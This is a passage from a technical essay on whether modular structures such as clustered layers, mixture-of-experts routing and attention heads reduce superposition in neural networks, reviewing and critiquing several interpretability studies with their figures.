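to the loss, where $d_{ij}$ is the distance between neurons $i$ and $j$. From time to time, they also swap the positions of two neurons if this lowers the penalty. Modules can then form wherever the task allows. On MNIST, accuracy fell only from 98.5% to 98.0%.

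Modules that look separate can still depend on one another. A network trained in this way on addition modulo 59 formed three parallel modules, visible in a drawing of its weights. Deleting any one of them reduced accuracy from 100% to between 15% and 34%. Liu and colleagues compare the modules to voters who correct one another's errors. Studying one module alone would reveal part of the calculation but not how the network gets the right answer.

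Some information also has to reach more than one module. In *Inducing, Detecting and Characterising Neural Modules*, Soligo, Ferraro and Boyle (2025) applied a connection-length penalty to small networks that steer an agent around a grid. The networks formed separate modules for horizontal and vertical movement. In one game, the agent had to reach the correct one of two keys. However strong the penalty was, both modules kept using information about which key was correct, because neither could determine a direction without it.

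In another game, where the agent had to reach a goal while avoiding moving obstacles, a strong penalty did make the modules fully independent. But the networks also relied more on the goal's position and less on the obstacles' positions, and the agent succeeded somewhat less often, so some of the independence seems to have come from the networks dropping features.

Language models probably share much more across tasks. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, extracted circuits for six tasks, including addition, logic and science questions, from five language models. When they built circuits out of attention heads and whole feed-forward layers, the circuits for different tasks had an average overlap of 0.56. Overlap here is the number of shared components divided by the number that appear in either circuit, so two circuits of equal size with this overlap share about 72%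 of their components. Deleting another task's circuit hurt performance on a task almost as much as deleting its own, with a difference of 0.7 percentage points.

In Llama 3.2 3B, 17 components appeared in the circuits for all six tasks, and 14 of them were feed-forward layers. Separate modules for each task would therefore lose a large amount of capacity to shared features, as in the capacity calculation.

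Li and Subramani got a different result when they built circuits out of individual neurons. Circuits for different tasks hardly overlapped, except those for two sets of science questions from the same benchmark. Deleting a task's own circuit did about 29 points more damage than deleting another task's. This suggests that a network could be split by task, but the neurons in a task's circuit varied a lot from example to example. Neurons that took part in at least half of a task's examples made up only about 4% of a typical example's circuit. A cluster small enough to study would therefore miss most of what the model does on any particular example.

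These numbers depend on the method used to find circuits. The 0.56 comes from one of two methods, whose circuits for the same task had an overlap of only 0.23. With the other method, tasks still shared large components, but less so, and the difference in damage rose from 0.7 to 5.4 points.

Superposition could explain some of the sharing. Li and Subramani point out that two tasks may use different features that sit in the same component. In that case, training with clusters might separate the features. It couldn't separate general-purpose machinery that every task needs, such as whatever turns words into a usable form. Li and Subramani suspect that the shared feed-forward layers do this kind of work, but they haven't shown it.

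Addition was an exception. Deleting the components found only in the addition circuit removed 95% of the models' accuracy on addition, compared with 25% on the other tasks. Some skills may be much easier to separate than others.

### The closest measurement so far

No one seems to have published a measurement of superposition in networks trained for clusterability with a fixed number of neurons. The closest work is *Expand Neurons, Not Parameters*, which splits neurons instead of clustering them. It replaces each neuron with two or four new ones and divides the original's inputs among them.

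The clearest results come from a task with known features. The network reads 32 true-or-false inputs in eight groups of four and has to detect whether any group has all four inputs true. With eight neurons, it was right 78.7% of the time. Doubling the number of neurons and keeping each group's inputs together raised accuracy to 99.4%, while splitting the inputs at random instead gave 88.7%. The summed capacity of the features, as Scherlis and colleagues define it, also rose.

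Some of that rise probably comes from the extra neurons, which raise the limit on total capacity. But networks also seem to use extra neurons better when the neurons' inputs are kept separate. Networks with just as many neurons and nonzero weights, but whose new neurons could have overlapping inputs, generally performed worse.

Clustering would not necessarily reduce superposition in a layer that stays the same size. The layer's capacity limit would not change, so separate inputs could help only if the unclustered network had been wasting some of its capacity. The same Boolean task would be a good test because we know every feature in advance and could directly compare the capacities of the same eight neurons with and without a clusterability penalty.

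## Mixtures of experts: blocks chosen by a router

In the networks considered so far, every block runs on every input. A mixture of experts adds a router, which picks a few blocks to run on each input. Many large language models use this design because it lets them have more parameters without doing more computation per token. Routing also changes the total number of dimensions and how rare each feature is inside a block, both of which the calculation for a fixed linear layer held constant.

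In a transformer, the mixture usually replaces a feed-forward layer. Each expert is a smaller feed-forward network with its own neurons. The router multiplies the residual stream by a matrix to get one score per expert, then keeps only the $k$ experts with the highest scores, a step known as top-k selection. It turns their scores into weights $g_e$ that add up to 1, and the layer's output is

$$y = \sum_{e \in \text{top-}k} g_e\,E_e(x)$$

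where $E_e(x)$ is the output of expert $e$ on input $x$. The language model Qwen3-30B-A3B, for example, has 128 experts in each layer and runs 8 of them on each token, so the average expert handles one token in sixteen. Training usually includes a load-balancing penalty, because routers otherwise tend to send nearly everything to a few experts.

### More dimensions and more frequent features

A layer with $E$ experts of $m$ neurons each has $Em$ dimensions, but if the router picks $k$ experts per input, the layer uses only $km$ of them at a time. Designers can therefore add dimensions by adding experts, with little extra computation. An ordinary layer with 100 features in 20 dimensions has a feature excess of 80. Five experts of 20 dimensions each, with one active at a time, still use 20 dimensions per input but have 100 in total. If each feature needed only one expert, no features would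 have to overlap. But this gain would come from the extra dimensions, and an ordinary layer with 100 dimensions could also hold all 100 features without overlap.

Routing can also make a feature less sparse within an expert. Suppose an expert handles a tenth of all inputs, including every input on which a certain feature is active. If the feature is active on 1% of all inputs, it is active on 10% of the expert's inputs. When two independent features are each active with probability $p$, sharing a dimension gives an error of $2p^2$, while dropping one feature gives an error of $p$. The error from sharing is therefore 2% of the error from dropping when $p$ is 1%, and 20% when $p$ is 10%.

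Sharing now has a smaller advantage, but it is still five times better than dropping a feature. The router would have to make a 1% feature fifty times as common among an expert's inputs before sharing was no longer better than dropping it. In a model that runs 8 of 128 experts, even if an average expert handled every occurrence of a feature, the feature would be only sixteen times as common among that expert's inputs.

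This arithmetic also assumes that the two features are independent within the expert's inputs. If they are instead independent across all inputs, they occur together on 0.01% of them. The expert handles all of these cases, so they make up 0.1% of its inputs, not 1%. The losses from sharing and dropping both rise tenfold, and the loss from sharing is still 2% of the loss from dropping. Concentrating features in one expert therefore doesn't weaken the case for superposition by itself. The case weakens if the router groups features that tend to occur together, as in an expert on a single topic, but it can strengthen if the router groups features from unrelated topics.

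### Fewer features in the same number of dimensions

The main evidence that experts reduce superposition comes from the toy models in *Sparsity and Superposition in Mixture of Experts* (Chaudhari, Nuer and Thorstenson, 2025). Each expert is a small version of the ReLU autoencoder of Elhage and colleagues, with its own weights and biases. The router receives the list of features directly, and the output is the weighted sum of the active experts' reconstructions.

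The first comparison uses 20 features, each 30% less important than the one before and active on 10% of inputs. An ordinary ("dense") model with six dimensions represents ten of them. A mixture of three two-dimensional experts, only one of which runs at a time, represents eight. Features in different experts can't interfere because the experts never run together, but some features inside one of the experts still overlap.

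The dense model has a feature excess of $10 - 6 = 4$, and the mixture's is at least $8 - 6 = 2$. The difference is no bigger than the drop in the number of represented features, so this comparison doesn't show that the mixture stores the same features with less overlap.

The second comparison has 100 equally important features and 20 dimensions in total, divided in four ways:

| Model | Dimensions per expert | Active experts | Dimensions used per input |
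|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Dense | 20 | – | 20 |
| 4 experts | 5 | 1 | 5 |
| 10 experts | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| 20 experts | 1 | 5 | 5 |

Chaudhari and colleagues estimated the number of features per dimension by adding up the squared lengths of the feature directions, since a fully represented feature has a length of about 1. The dense model had the most features per dimension, and this figure fell as the number of experts rose from 4 to 10 to 20. The mixtures tended towards one feature per dimension, or about 20 features in total. They write that the dense model uses superposition to represent more features than the mixtures do.

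The dense model also had a lower loss at every level of sparsity, by about 0.03 to 0.08. So at least part of the apparent reduction in superposition probably came from dropping features, which would not count as removing superposition. The mixtures had other handicaps. At a density of 10%, an average input has ten active features, but no mixture can use more than five dimensions on it. In the model with 20 experts, each active expert contributes only about a fifth of the output, so a feature stored in just one of them comes out at about a fifth of its strength unless the network makes its direction longer.

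But dropped features don't explain the trend among the mixtures. The model with 20 experts had the fewest features per dimension of any model, yet the loss came closer to the dense model's as the number of experts grew. If the mixtures with more experts had dropped more features, we would expect their loss to rise. Perhaps the router made better use of the experts when there were more of them, since there are 15,504 ways to choose five experts from 20 and only four ways to choose one from four. The trend may also come from how the paper counts features.

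### A factor of $k$

The paper defines a mixture's features per dimension as

$$\frac{1}{k}\sum_{e} p_e\,\frac{\lVert W^e\rVert_F^2}{m}$$

where $\lVert W^e\rVert_F^2$ is the total squared length of the feature directions in expert $e$. It describes $p_e$ as the probability that the router uses the expert, but also as the expert's average weight after top-k selection. These are different quantities.

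If $p_e$ is the probability that an input uses expert $e$, the probabilities add up to $k$ because each input uses $k$ experts. Dividing by $k$ therefore gives a weighted average over the experts. If $p_e$ is instead the expert's average weight, the values already add up to 1, and dividing by $k$ makes the result $k$ times too small.

The choice doesn't affect the model with four experts, where $k$ is 1. But if the researchers used weights, the correct figures are twice as high for 10 experts and five times as high for 20. An apparent value of 1 for the model with 20 experts would then mean five features in every one-dimensional expert, which is heavy superposition. That would also help explain its relatively low loss. If they used probabilities, the reported trend is correct, and the falling loss needs another explanation.

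The comparison between the dense model and the four experts is therefore the most reliable part of the result. The claim that superposition keeps falling as experts are added is much less certain, because $k$ rises with the number of experts.

### How little the experts separated

Chaudhari and colleagues also looked at which features get a dimension to themselves, using 20 features and four experts of five dimensions each. When a few features were much more important than the rest, the most important features that the router had initially sent to each expert got their own dimensions there. When all features were equally important, every feature was in superposition, with more interference. Features that the router had initially sent to an expert still overlapped about one standard deviation less than the others in that expert.

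This doesn't fit well with the finding of roughly one feature per dimension, which also came from models with equally important features. Routing may contribute little to the clean features in the first case. The paper gives the sparsity as 0.1, which by its definition means each feature is active on 90% of inputs. When features are that common, a dense autoencoder also separates only the most important ones.

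The largest experiment had 100 features and ten experts with ten dimensions each. The researchers trained 100 models with ordinary random starting weights and another 100 in which the router initially assigned a set of features to each expert. They then counted how many features each expert represented with little or no overlap:

| Separate features in the expert | Random start | Assigned start |
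|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 461 | 335 |
| 1 | 387 | 382 |
| 2 | 138 | 227 |
| 3 | 13 | 47 |
| 4 | 1 | 8 |
| 5 | 0 | 1 |

These models had 100 dimensions for 100 features, so every feature could have had its own dimension. But each expert had ten dimensions and separated, on average, only 0.7 features with a random start and 1.0 with an assigned start.

The reason is probably that the router sends each input to one expert with all its active features, and can't divide those features among experts. In the models with a random start, an expert with one separate feature ran on 9.6% of all inputs and on 17.9% of the inputs that contained the feature. The feature was only 1.9 times as common in the expert's inputs as overall, far short of the ideal of 10 times. Other experts handled the remaining 82% of its occurrences, and each had to either represent the feature too or lose it. Even with an assigned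 start, the feature was only 2.4 times as common in the expert's inputs as overall.

An expert may need its own copy of any feature that could appear alongside the features that led the router to choose that expert. Routing can therefore waste dimensions by duplicating features, as fixed blocks do when several of them need the same feature.

### One expert for every combination

Another set of experiments held the *active* size constant, for example by comparing a one-dimensional dense model with two or three one-dimensional experts. The experts had less feature overlap and lower loss, and the abrupt changes between arrangements found in dense autoencoders became gradual. But three experts have three times as many dimensions in total, so we should expect less overlap even if routing has no special benefit.

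A model with two features and three one-dimensional experts shows how the extra dimensions help. In the worst run, the router sent every input to a single expert, and the loss was 0.08. In the best run, the loss was 0.025, and the router used one expert when only the first feature was active, another when only the second was, and the third when both were.

Chaudhari and colleagues generalize this. They assume that at most $a$ features are active at once, and they include an expert with $a$ dimensions for every possible combination of $a$ features. The router picks the expert that matches the input, so each active feature has its own dimension and the reconstruction is perfect.

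A linear router is enough for this. If two features are active at a time and each expert's score is the sum of the strengths of its two features, the expert that holds both active features always gets the highest score.

The drawback is the number of experts. If 2 of 20 features are active at a time, there are $\binom{20}{2} = 190$ combinations, each with its own expert. These experts need 380 dimensions in total, and every feature is stored in 19 of them. A dense layer could keep the same features apart in 20 dimensions. If 5 of 100 features are active, there are $\binom{100}{5} = 75{,}287{,}520$ experts with about 376 million dimensions in total.

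The construction proves that routing can eliminate overlap with very few active dimensions, but it uses an enormous number of total dimensions. It also relies on a router that can distinguish every feature without interference. The router in the toy models receives the list of features directly, whereas a language model's router receives the residual stream, where the features probably already overlap.

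### Two designs meant to be readable

Two groups have built language models with experts that they hoped would be easier to interpret. In *Mixture of Experts Made Intrinsically Interpretable*, Yang, Venhoff and colleagues (2025) observe that a mixture is equivalent to one very wide feed-forward layer in which most neurons are switched off. Inside a standard expert, however, nearly all neurons are active, so they can still be polysemantic. In their model, MoE-X, the experts use ReLU, which sets many activations to exactly zero, and the router estimates how many neurons would be active in each expert and favors those with the fewest.

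They trained small models on records of chess games, because the position on the board provides a known set of properties to look for. Coverage measures how well the best single neuron detects each property, and reconstruction measures how much of the board the neurons reveal together. Both range from 0 to 1:

| Model | Loss | Coverage | Reconstruction |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Dense (GELU) | 0.213 | 0.356 | 0.608 |
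| Dense with SoLU | 0.216 | 0.306 | 0.343 |
| Ordinary mixture | 0.212 | 0.424 | 0.734 |
| With the new router only | – | 0.404 | 0.740 |
| With ReLU only | – | 0.418 | 0.829 |
| MoE-X | 0.211 | 0.428 | 0.840 |

The ordinary mixture scored much better than the dense model. Most of the further improvement in reconstruction came from ReLU, which cut the number of active neurons from about 4,091 to 166. The new router added little. The small version of MoE-X also did better than a small GPT-2 on ordinary text, with a perplexity of 19.4 compared with 22.8 on one test set.

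The researchers matched the models by active neurons. The dense layer had 4,096, while the mixtures had eight experts of 2,048 each, or 16,384 in total, with two experts running at a time. A layer with four times as many neurons can give more features a neuron of their own. The coverage score uses the best neuron for each property, so a larger layer also provides four times as many candidates. Width alone helped in the dense models that Yang and colleagues trained in a preliminary study. One with 8,192 neurons reached a coverage of 0.53, higher than any mixture in the table, though the experiments may not be directly comparable. The researchers suggest that wide, sparse layers are easier to interpret because they minimize superposition, but they didn't measure the angles between features inside an expert.

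The second design goes much further in the number of experts. Park, Ahn and colleagues (2025), in *Monet*, describe language models with 262,144 experts in every layer. To make this affordable, they build each expert from two parts, with 512 choices for each part. In one version, the parts are the two weight matrices of a small feed-forward network:

$$E_{ij}(x) = V_j\,\sigma(U_i x + b_i) + c_j$$

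The $512 \times 512$ combinations are built from only 512 matrices of each kind. Experts (3, 7) and (3, 8), for example, have the same neurons and differ only in how they use the neurons' outputs. Multiplying the number of experts by four only doubles the number of neurons, so the number of experts is a poor guide to the number of dimensions.

Park and colleagues showed that many of these experts have recognizable subjects, such as US states or chemical compounds. To test whether they could remove one subject without damaging others, they deleted the experts associated with one programming language from a model trained on code, then gave the model 100 attempts at each problem. Deleting the Python experts reduced the share of Python problems it solved by 30.6 percentage points, but reduced its success in five other languages by only 1.1 points on average. Deleting the experts for each of the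 other languages reduced success in that language by 9.1 to 26.6 points, and in the remaining languages by an average of no more than 1.8. Making subjects separable seems to have reduced performance only slightly. At about four billion parameters, the better version of Monet averaged 0.511 on a set of benchmarks, compared with 0.520 for a dense model.

This is good evidence that the experts divide knowledge by subject, at least for programming languages. It doesn't show whether the features inside a Python expert overlap, because deleting the expert removes all of them. When Yang and colleagues trained Monet and a dense model on chess, however, Monet's neurons scored lower than the dense model's (0.283 against 0.312 for coverage). They suspect this is because Monet's routing method makes the experts' scores depend on one another, which keeps the experts from working independently.

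### Inside the experts of ordinary language models

Most mixtures were built for efficiency, not interpretability, so they are a better test of what routing does by itself. In *The Expert Strikes Back*, Herbst, Wermter and Lee (2026) compared 12 models, some dense and some mixtures, on 58 concepts such as parts of speech and elements of code. For each concept, they trained simple classifiers that could use only a few neurons. In the mixtures, a classifier using one neuron often did nearly as well as one using 64, while in the dense models it usually took more than one neuron. The advantage was larger in mixtures that activate a smaller share of their experts. It also held between OLMoE-1B-7B, a mixture with one billion active parameters, and a dense model from the same family with seven billion.

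However, the procedure gives the mixtures several advantages. For each concept, the researchers reported the best layer and, in mixtures, the best expert. Qwen3-30B-A3B has 48 layers of 128 experts, which gives 6,144 places to find a good neuron, while a dense model has a few dozen layers. The researchers also tested each expert only on tokens that the router had sent to it. If 90% of those tokens are closing brackets, a classifier that always answers "closing bracket" gets an F1 score, a common measure of accuracy, of 0.95 without using the neurons.

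Even a perfect test of this kind would measure whether features line up with neurons, and rotation can change that alignment without changing how much the features overlap. Herbst and colleagues infer from their classifiers that superposition is reduced, but add that some probably remains.

Counting the features in each expert would be more direct, and Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) come closest to doing so in *SAE Interprets MoE*. They trained sparse autoencoders with 1,048,576 directions, or latents, on the output of three layers of Qwen3-30B-A3B. Because the output is a weighted sum over experts, they could calculate exactly how much each expert contributed to each latent. They count an expert as dominating a latent if it supplies at least 20% of the latent's activation on average. Between 57% and 62% of latents had exactly one dominating expert.

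The average expert dominated 10,786, 9,170 and 11,439 latents in the three layers. Each expert in this model has 768 neurons, so its outputs can span at most 768 dimensions. If every latent were a real feature, the average expert in the middle layer would have to represent about twelve features per dimension.

But the size of the autoencoder largely determines this number. Dividing 1,048,576 latents evenly among 128 experts gives 8,192 each. With an autoencoder of 32,768 latents and the same pattern of dominance, the average expert in the middle layer would have about 290 latents, fewer than its number of neurons. Zhuo and colleagues acknowledge that an autoencoder can split one feature into several latents. Their counts are consistent with heavy superposition inside experts, but don't establish it.

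Experts can have quite narrow subjects. In one expert, 86.7% of the sampled latents concerned Java, compared with 1.9% in a sample from other experts. Another expert covered two unrelated subjects, physical exercise and algorithms.

In *RouterInterp*, Lasy, Cai and Ayonrinde (2026) argue that such mixtures of subjects are normal. For each expert in a layer of gpt-oss-20b and a layer of OLMoE-1B-7B, they found the 20 autoencoder features that best predicted when the router would choose it. They then sorted the features of all experts into about 50 clusters by meaning. An expert's features would fall into one cluster if the expert had a single subject, and into about 16.6 if the features were random. The averages for the two models were 11.3 and 10.8. One expert responded to both "C/C++ preprocessor directives" and "spices and herbs".

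The two studies used different models. Zhuo and colleagues examined what experts contribute to the output, while Lasy and colleagues examined what makes the router choose them. The 86.7% also comes from one of a few experts picked as examples. So the findings don't contradict each other, but they have different implications for superposition. Java features often occur together and would interfere if they overlapped, while herbs and preprocessor directives can share neurons with little interference.

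Lasy and colleagues think this is why routers group unrelated features. If they are right, routing creates blocks in which superposition works especially well, so the incentive for it remains. They offer load balancing as a second explanation. A small batch of training text covers few subjects, so spreading its tokens evenly over all the experts splits up each subject. This is less convincing for OLMoE, which was trained on batches of four million tokens. No one has tested either explanation directly yet, and the study measured the range of subjects in an expert, not the angles between its features.

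A specific meaning may correspond to a sequence of experts rather than a single expert. In *Polysemantic Experts, Monosemantic Paths*, Ye, Yuan and Sharkey (2026) split the residual stream into the part that affects a router's choices and the part that doesn't. In six mixture-of-experts models, the part that affects routing contained little information about a token's language, identity or position, except in the earliest and last layers. Individual experts responded to many unrelated things, but tokens that passed through the same sequence of experts across nine consecutive layers of gpt-oss-20b often had related meanings, such as "overseas" in English and its equivalents in Chinese.

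A feature with a clear path doesn't get its own dimensions, because each expert on that path is also on many others. The split also suggests why experts might need copies of the same features. If a router doesn't sort tokens by language or position, many of its experts will receive tokens of every kind and may each have to process that information.

Any separation between experts also ends at the layer's output, where the model adds their contributions to the same residual stream. In Qwen3-30B-A3B, the eight active experts have 6,144 neurons in total, but the residual stream has only 2,048 dimensions. Even if each of those neurons represented exactly one feature, the features could not all be at right angles to one another in the residual stream.

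## Attention heads as built-in blocks

Language models already contain a kind of block structure. Their attention layers, which move information from one token to another, consist of parallel heads. Each head works in its own small space, which has 64 dimensions in Pythia-160M and 128 in Llama-3.1-8B. Unlike the experts in a mixture-of-experts model, every head runs on every token. Researchers have studied heads in many ordinary language models, so we can ask whether functions stay within individual heads without having to train a new network.

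### What a head can write and where it can look

For each token $i$, a head multiplies the residual stream vector $x_i$ by one matrix to get a query. It multiplies the vector $x_j$ of every token up to that point by another matrix to get a key. The dot product of the two is a score:

$$s_{ij} = (W_Q x_i)\cdot(W_K x_j)$$

A softmax turns the scores into positive weights $A_{ij}$, which form the head's attention pattern. The head uses them to average information from the tokens, then writes the result to the residual stream:

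$$o_i = W_O \sum_j A_{ij}\, W_V x_j$$

$W_V$ compresses each vector to the head's 64 or 128 dimensions. $W_O$ expands the attention-weighted average of these compressed vectors back to the width of the residual stream, where the layer adds up the outputs of all its heads.

The outputs of a 64-dimensional head lie in a space of at most 64 dimensions, so by the capacity bound the head can't write more than 64 features without some overlap.

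A head can be limited by its attention pattern even when it has plenty of unused dimensions, because at each token it has only one set of attention weights, which applies to everything it moves. Suppose the next word depends on the gender of a person named at token 3 and on the city named at token 7. A head that attends equally to both tokens copies what it reads from each at half weight. If token 7's vector also carries a gender, from someone else in the sentence, the head mixes the two genders, however many dimensions it has. A second head with its own pattern avoids the problem, since each head can then attend to one of the two tokens.

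All attention heads read from and write to the same residual stream, and the architecture doesn't force them to use separate subspaces. GPT-2 small has 12 layers of 12 heads, with 64 dimensions per head and 768 in the residual stream. The heads in one layer could write to separate subspaces by filling all 768 dimensions, but all 144 heads would need 9,216 dimensions to do so.

### Several functions in one head

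Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024), in *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders*, inspected every head in GPT-2 small. In each layer, they concatenated the outputs of the 12 heads, before $W_O$ mixes them, and trained a sparse autoencoder on the result. Each feature the autoencoder learned is a direction with 12 slices, one per head, and the length of a slice indicates how much that head contributes. For each head, they examined the ten features to which it contributed the largest share. All ten were closely related in only 14 of the 144 heads, which suggests that about 90% of the heads perform at least two tasks.

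They checked one case without the autoencoder. The features of head 10.2 (layer 10, head 2) suggested that it performs two tasks: copying digits, as in "Image 2/8 ... Image 5/8", and completing web addresses that end in random-looking characters. They wrote test sequences for both tasks and removed the heads in layer 10 one at a time. Removing 10.2 had the largest effect on the loss in both tasks.

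The 90% is a rough estimate based on human judgment of ten features per head, and a common theme may be hard to spot in such a small sample. No one seems to have repeated the count on a larger model. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026), a survey, says each head performs more functions in larger models, but cites no measurement.

*HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) describes an early head in Anthropic's Claude Haiku 3.5 that previous research had linked to measuring line width in text. The head attends from each newline to an earlier one, but it also connects the two tokens of a year, such as 1 and 776, and the pieces of long words, such as "interpret" and "ability". These three behaviors covered most of the examples the researchers saw, and the head's queries, keys and outputs each formed separate clusters for the different behaviors.

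Another head in the same model shows how much such counts depend on what we call a function. It picks out the answers to multiple-choice questions, but is also active in sentiment classification and in dialogues between two speakers. Different features drive it in each case, so a list of those features would probably make the head look polysemantic. Yet each time it finds and copies content that the model has marked as relevant. Luger and colleagues' best guess is that this is a single function, though they aren't fully convinced.

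A head can have several unrelated functions without any superposition. Luger and colleagues point out that a neuron writes along a single direction, so other neurons are needed to distinguish its meanings. A head can write about years along one direction and about newlines along a perpendicular one, and later layers can read both without interference. The ten features that Kissane and colleagues examined per head would easily fit into 64 dimensions without overlapping, so their count doesn't establish superposition inside heads. Luger and colleagues haven't determined whether their three-function head has any.

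The clearest case of overlap inside a head comes from a toy model. In *Singular Vectors of Attention Heads Align with Features*, Franco, Loughridge and Crovella (2026) added an attention head to the ReLU autoencoder of Elhage and colleagues. They trained the head to attend from one token to another when the first contained a certain feature and the second contained that feature's partner. Singular value decomposition splits the matrix that determines the attention scores, $W_Q^\top W_K$, into orthogonal channels, at most one per head dimension. Each channel matches one direction in the first token with one in the second.

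When a head had 20 pairs of features to detect, each pair got its own channel. When a head had more features than dimensions, such as 20 features in five dimensions, most channels still carried one feature each, and the surplus features mainly shared the weakest channel. This sharing is superposition inside a block, in the part of the head that computes attention patterns.

### One function across several heads

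In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates — May 2023*, Jermyn, Olah and Henighan trained one-layer transformers on rules called skip-trigrams, such as "if x appeared earlier and the current token is a, predict P". They chose rules that share the earlier token but require different predictions. A head that attends to x writes the same thing whatever the current token is, so a single head can't implement several of these rules without errors. When there were more rules than heads, the models spread each rule over at least two heads.

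An invented example with three rules and two heads shows how this can work. When head 1 attends to x, it adds 2 to the score of P, −2 to Q and 1 to R. Head 2 adds −2, 2 and 1 to the same scores, in that order.

| Current token | Heads that attend to x | P | Q | R |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| a | 1 | 2 | −2 | 1 |
| b | 2 | −2 | 2 | 1 |
| c | 1 and 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 |

The correct prediction has the highest score in every row, but neither head predicts R by itself. Someone who studied only head 1 would conclude that it predicts P and might dismiss its effect on R as noise.

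Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) describes a second toy model, which learns to mix five known functions, each with its own attention pattern and output weights, into two heads. The five functions arranged themselves much like the features in the earlier autoencoders, but usually only when their output weights were sparse. The model received the attention patterns ready-made and could combine them freely, whereas a real head has to compute its pattern from queries and keys. Toy results like this can also look less convincing later. After a commenter outlined a more trivial solution to the task used in *An OV-Coherent Toy Model of Attention Head Superposition*, a follow-up to the 2023 experiment, one of its creators replied that they were "a lot less impressed" by the work in retrospect.

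In *Progress on Attention* (2025), Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues tested an 18-layer language model. They trained a multi-token transcoder, a wide network that imitates an attention layer using 100,000 features. Each feature moves one piece of information, using its own mixture of the original heads' attention patterns. In a second version, each feature could use only one head's pattern. To reach the same error, this version usually needed two to four times as many active features, and its features more often connected seemingly unrelated tokens.

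The researchers treated this as moderate evidence that functions extend across heads, but some of the gap could come from the extra flexibility of mixtures. For example, many features in the first version attended positively to the current token and negatively to the previous one. No single head can do this because its attention weights are all positive.

They also looked for functions that span layers. An autoencoder trained on two layers together needed about half as many active features as two separate autoencoders to reach the same error. They called this significant evidence of cross-layer representations. But if both layers move the same feature, separate autoencoders count it twice and a joint one counts it once. That alone could halve the number, even if no two features overlap.

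He, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition*, estimated how common it is for a function to involve several heads. Their method, Lorsa, replaces an attention layer with thousands of small heads that each write along a single direction. In Pythia-160M, about 6,000 small heads replaced the 12 in each layer, with 64 active per token. The researchers then calculated how many original heads it took to account for 90% of each small head's output. The answer was one for about half of the small heads, two for a quarter, three for an eighth and more than three for the rest. (Their main text says that about 25% are spread across multiple heads, which fits these figures only if "multiple" means three or more.)

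When a function draws on two heads, it may just be that both heads perform it. One of the small heads predicts a repeated "you" and draws almost equally on two original heads. Both are induction heads, which find an earlier occurrence of the current text and copy what came next. Induction heads can also handle different cases. Kissane and colleagues studied two induction heads in layer 5 of GPT-2 small using passages that repeated several tokens. When they changed the text so that only one token matched, head 5.1's average attention to the expected token fell from 0.55 to 0.05, so this head apparently handles longer matches. Head 5.5's average attention was still 0.43.

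Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) give the most detailed example in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*. They split the weight matrices of a four-layer, 67-million-parameter language model into simple parts. They trained these parts so that each input needs only a few of them and removing the others hardly changes the output, even when the combination removed is chosen to do damage. A part can span all the heads in a layer, and none of the query or key parts they plotted was confined to a single head.

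One query part controlled attention to recent tokens in several heads at once. Removing it greatly reduced this attention in every head that normally had a lot of it, while removing any other query part had no noticeable effect. The head that attended most to the previous token put only about 60% of its attention there. It also attended to punctuation and line breaks, through a key part that acted across several heads. So the relationship between heads and functions in this layer is many-to-many.

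But the heads that share the previous-token pattern seem to use it to move different information. The spaces they read from overlap about as much as random spaces would, or slightly less. Bushnaq and colleagues tentatively suggest that this lets the model move more information than one head could read. If so, the function needs several heads because each head has a limited number of dimensions, and it would need them even if none of the features overlapped.

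In May 2026, Luger and colleagues wrote that they suspected some functions were in superposition across heads but had "no confirmed example in a real LLM". They want to see a behavior that is hard to recognize in any one head but clear in several together. Attention to the previous token probably doesn't qualify, since it is visible in each head separately. Their position is more cautious than the 2025 update, which reported "significant evidence of attention superposition". The caution seems justified, because there is good evidence that heads share work but much less that they do so by letting different functions overlap.

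### Taking an attention layer apart

All four methods can find units that extend over several heads, but they treat patterns and outputs differently:

| Method | Attention patterns | What each unit writes |
|---|---|---|
| Autoencoder on head outputs (Kissane and colleagues) | The model's own | One direction |
| Multi-token transcoder (Jermyn and colleagues) | Mixtures of the model's own | One direction |
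| Lorsa (He and colleagues) | Newly learned, shared by groups of small heads | One direction |
| Parameter decomposition (Bushnaq and colleagues) | Built from pairs of query and key parts | One direction per output part |

Because each small head in Lorsa has a single output direction, an original head can seem to perform more functions than it does. A head that copies any repeated token performs one function, but it writes along many directions. Kissane and colleagues found hundreds of features that each predict one particular repeated token. Lorsa has 6,000 small heads, about eight for every dimension in the original layer, but the researchers chose that total in advance, as with the autoencoder features counted in experts. Most of the small heads are also inactive.

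Attention patterns have been harder to simplify than head outputs. Lorsa's small heads needed only one output dimension, but Lorsa became much less accurate when they had fewer than 64 query and key dimensions, the number in the original heads. It also got much worse when it had fewer separate sets of query and key weights than the layer had heads. Jermyn and colleagues tried to rebuild attention patterns from features that each match a single query direction with a single key direction, but couldn't approximate the patterns closely with a reasonable number of active features.

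Franco and colleagues, however, found evidence in GPT-2 and Pythia that an individual score often depends on only a few channels. Both findings can be true if different pairs of tokens use different channels. We can't tell from them how many features share a channel in a real head, so we can't yet say whether the crowding in the toy model also occurs in language models.

### Heads as a test of imposed blocks

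Overlapping features within a head are superposition inside a block. Block boundaries don't contain a function that extends over several heads, because later layers read the sum of the heads' outputs. A stricter design could give each head its own part of the residual stream to read and write. Existing heads are closer to the clustered layers of Golechha and colleagues, which also had unconstrained layers on either side.

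Attention heads may be a poor proxy for blocks designed to make a network interpretable. Designers use several heads to improve performance, and ordinary training doesn't penalize heads for sharing a function or relying on one another. A network trained with such a penalty might keep its functions separate. Studying heads therefore tests only the weaker claim that block structure by itself doesn't prevent superposition.

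The toy model of Franco and colleagues suggests how additional pressure might change the way features share dimensions. Without the head, its 20 features filled ten dimensions as opposite pairs. When the head also had to detect one pair of features, those two moved to right angles with all the others, and each got a full dimension. The other 18 features had to share the remaining eight dimensions, which lowered their average capacity from one half to at most 0.44. If the network still represented all 20, its feature excess stayed at ten, and the overlap had moved to the features the head didn't use.

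## How to measure whether superposition left or moved

In a real network, researchers have to estimate the features before they can measure their overlap, and the estimate can change for reasons unrelated to any constraint. A useful test therefore compares networks with and without blocks and measures both the same way.

### From activations to a count

The usual instrument is a sparse autoencoder. It turns a layer's activations $x$ into a longer list of numbers $z$, then rebuilds the activations from that list:

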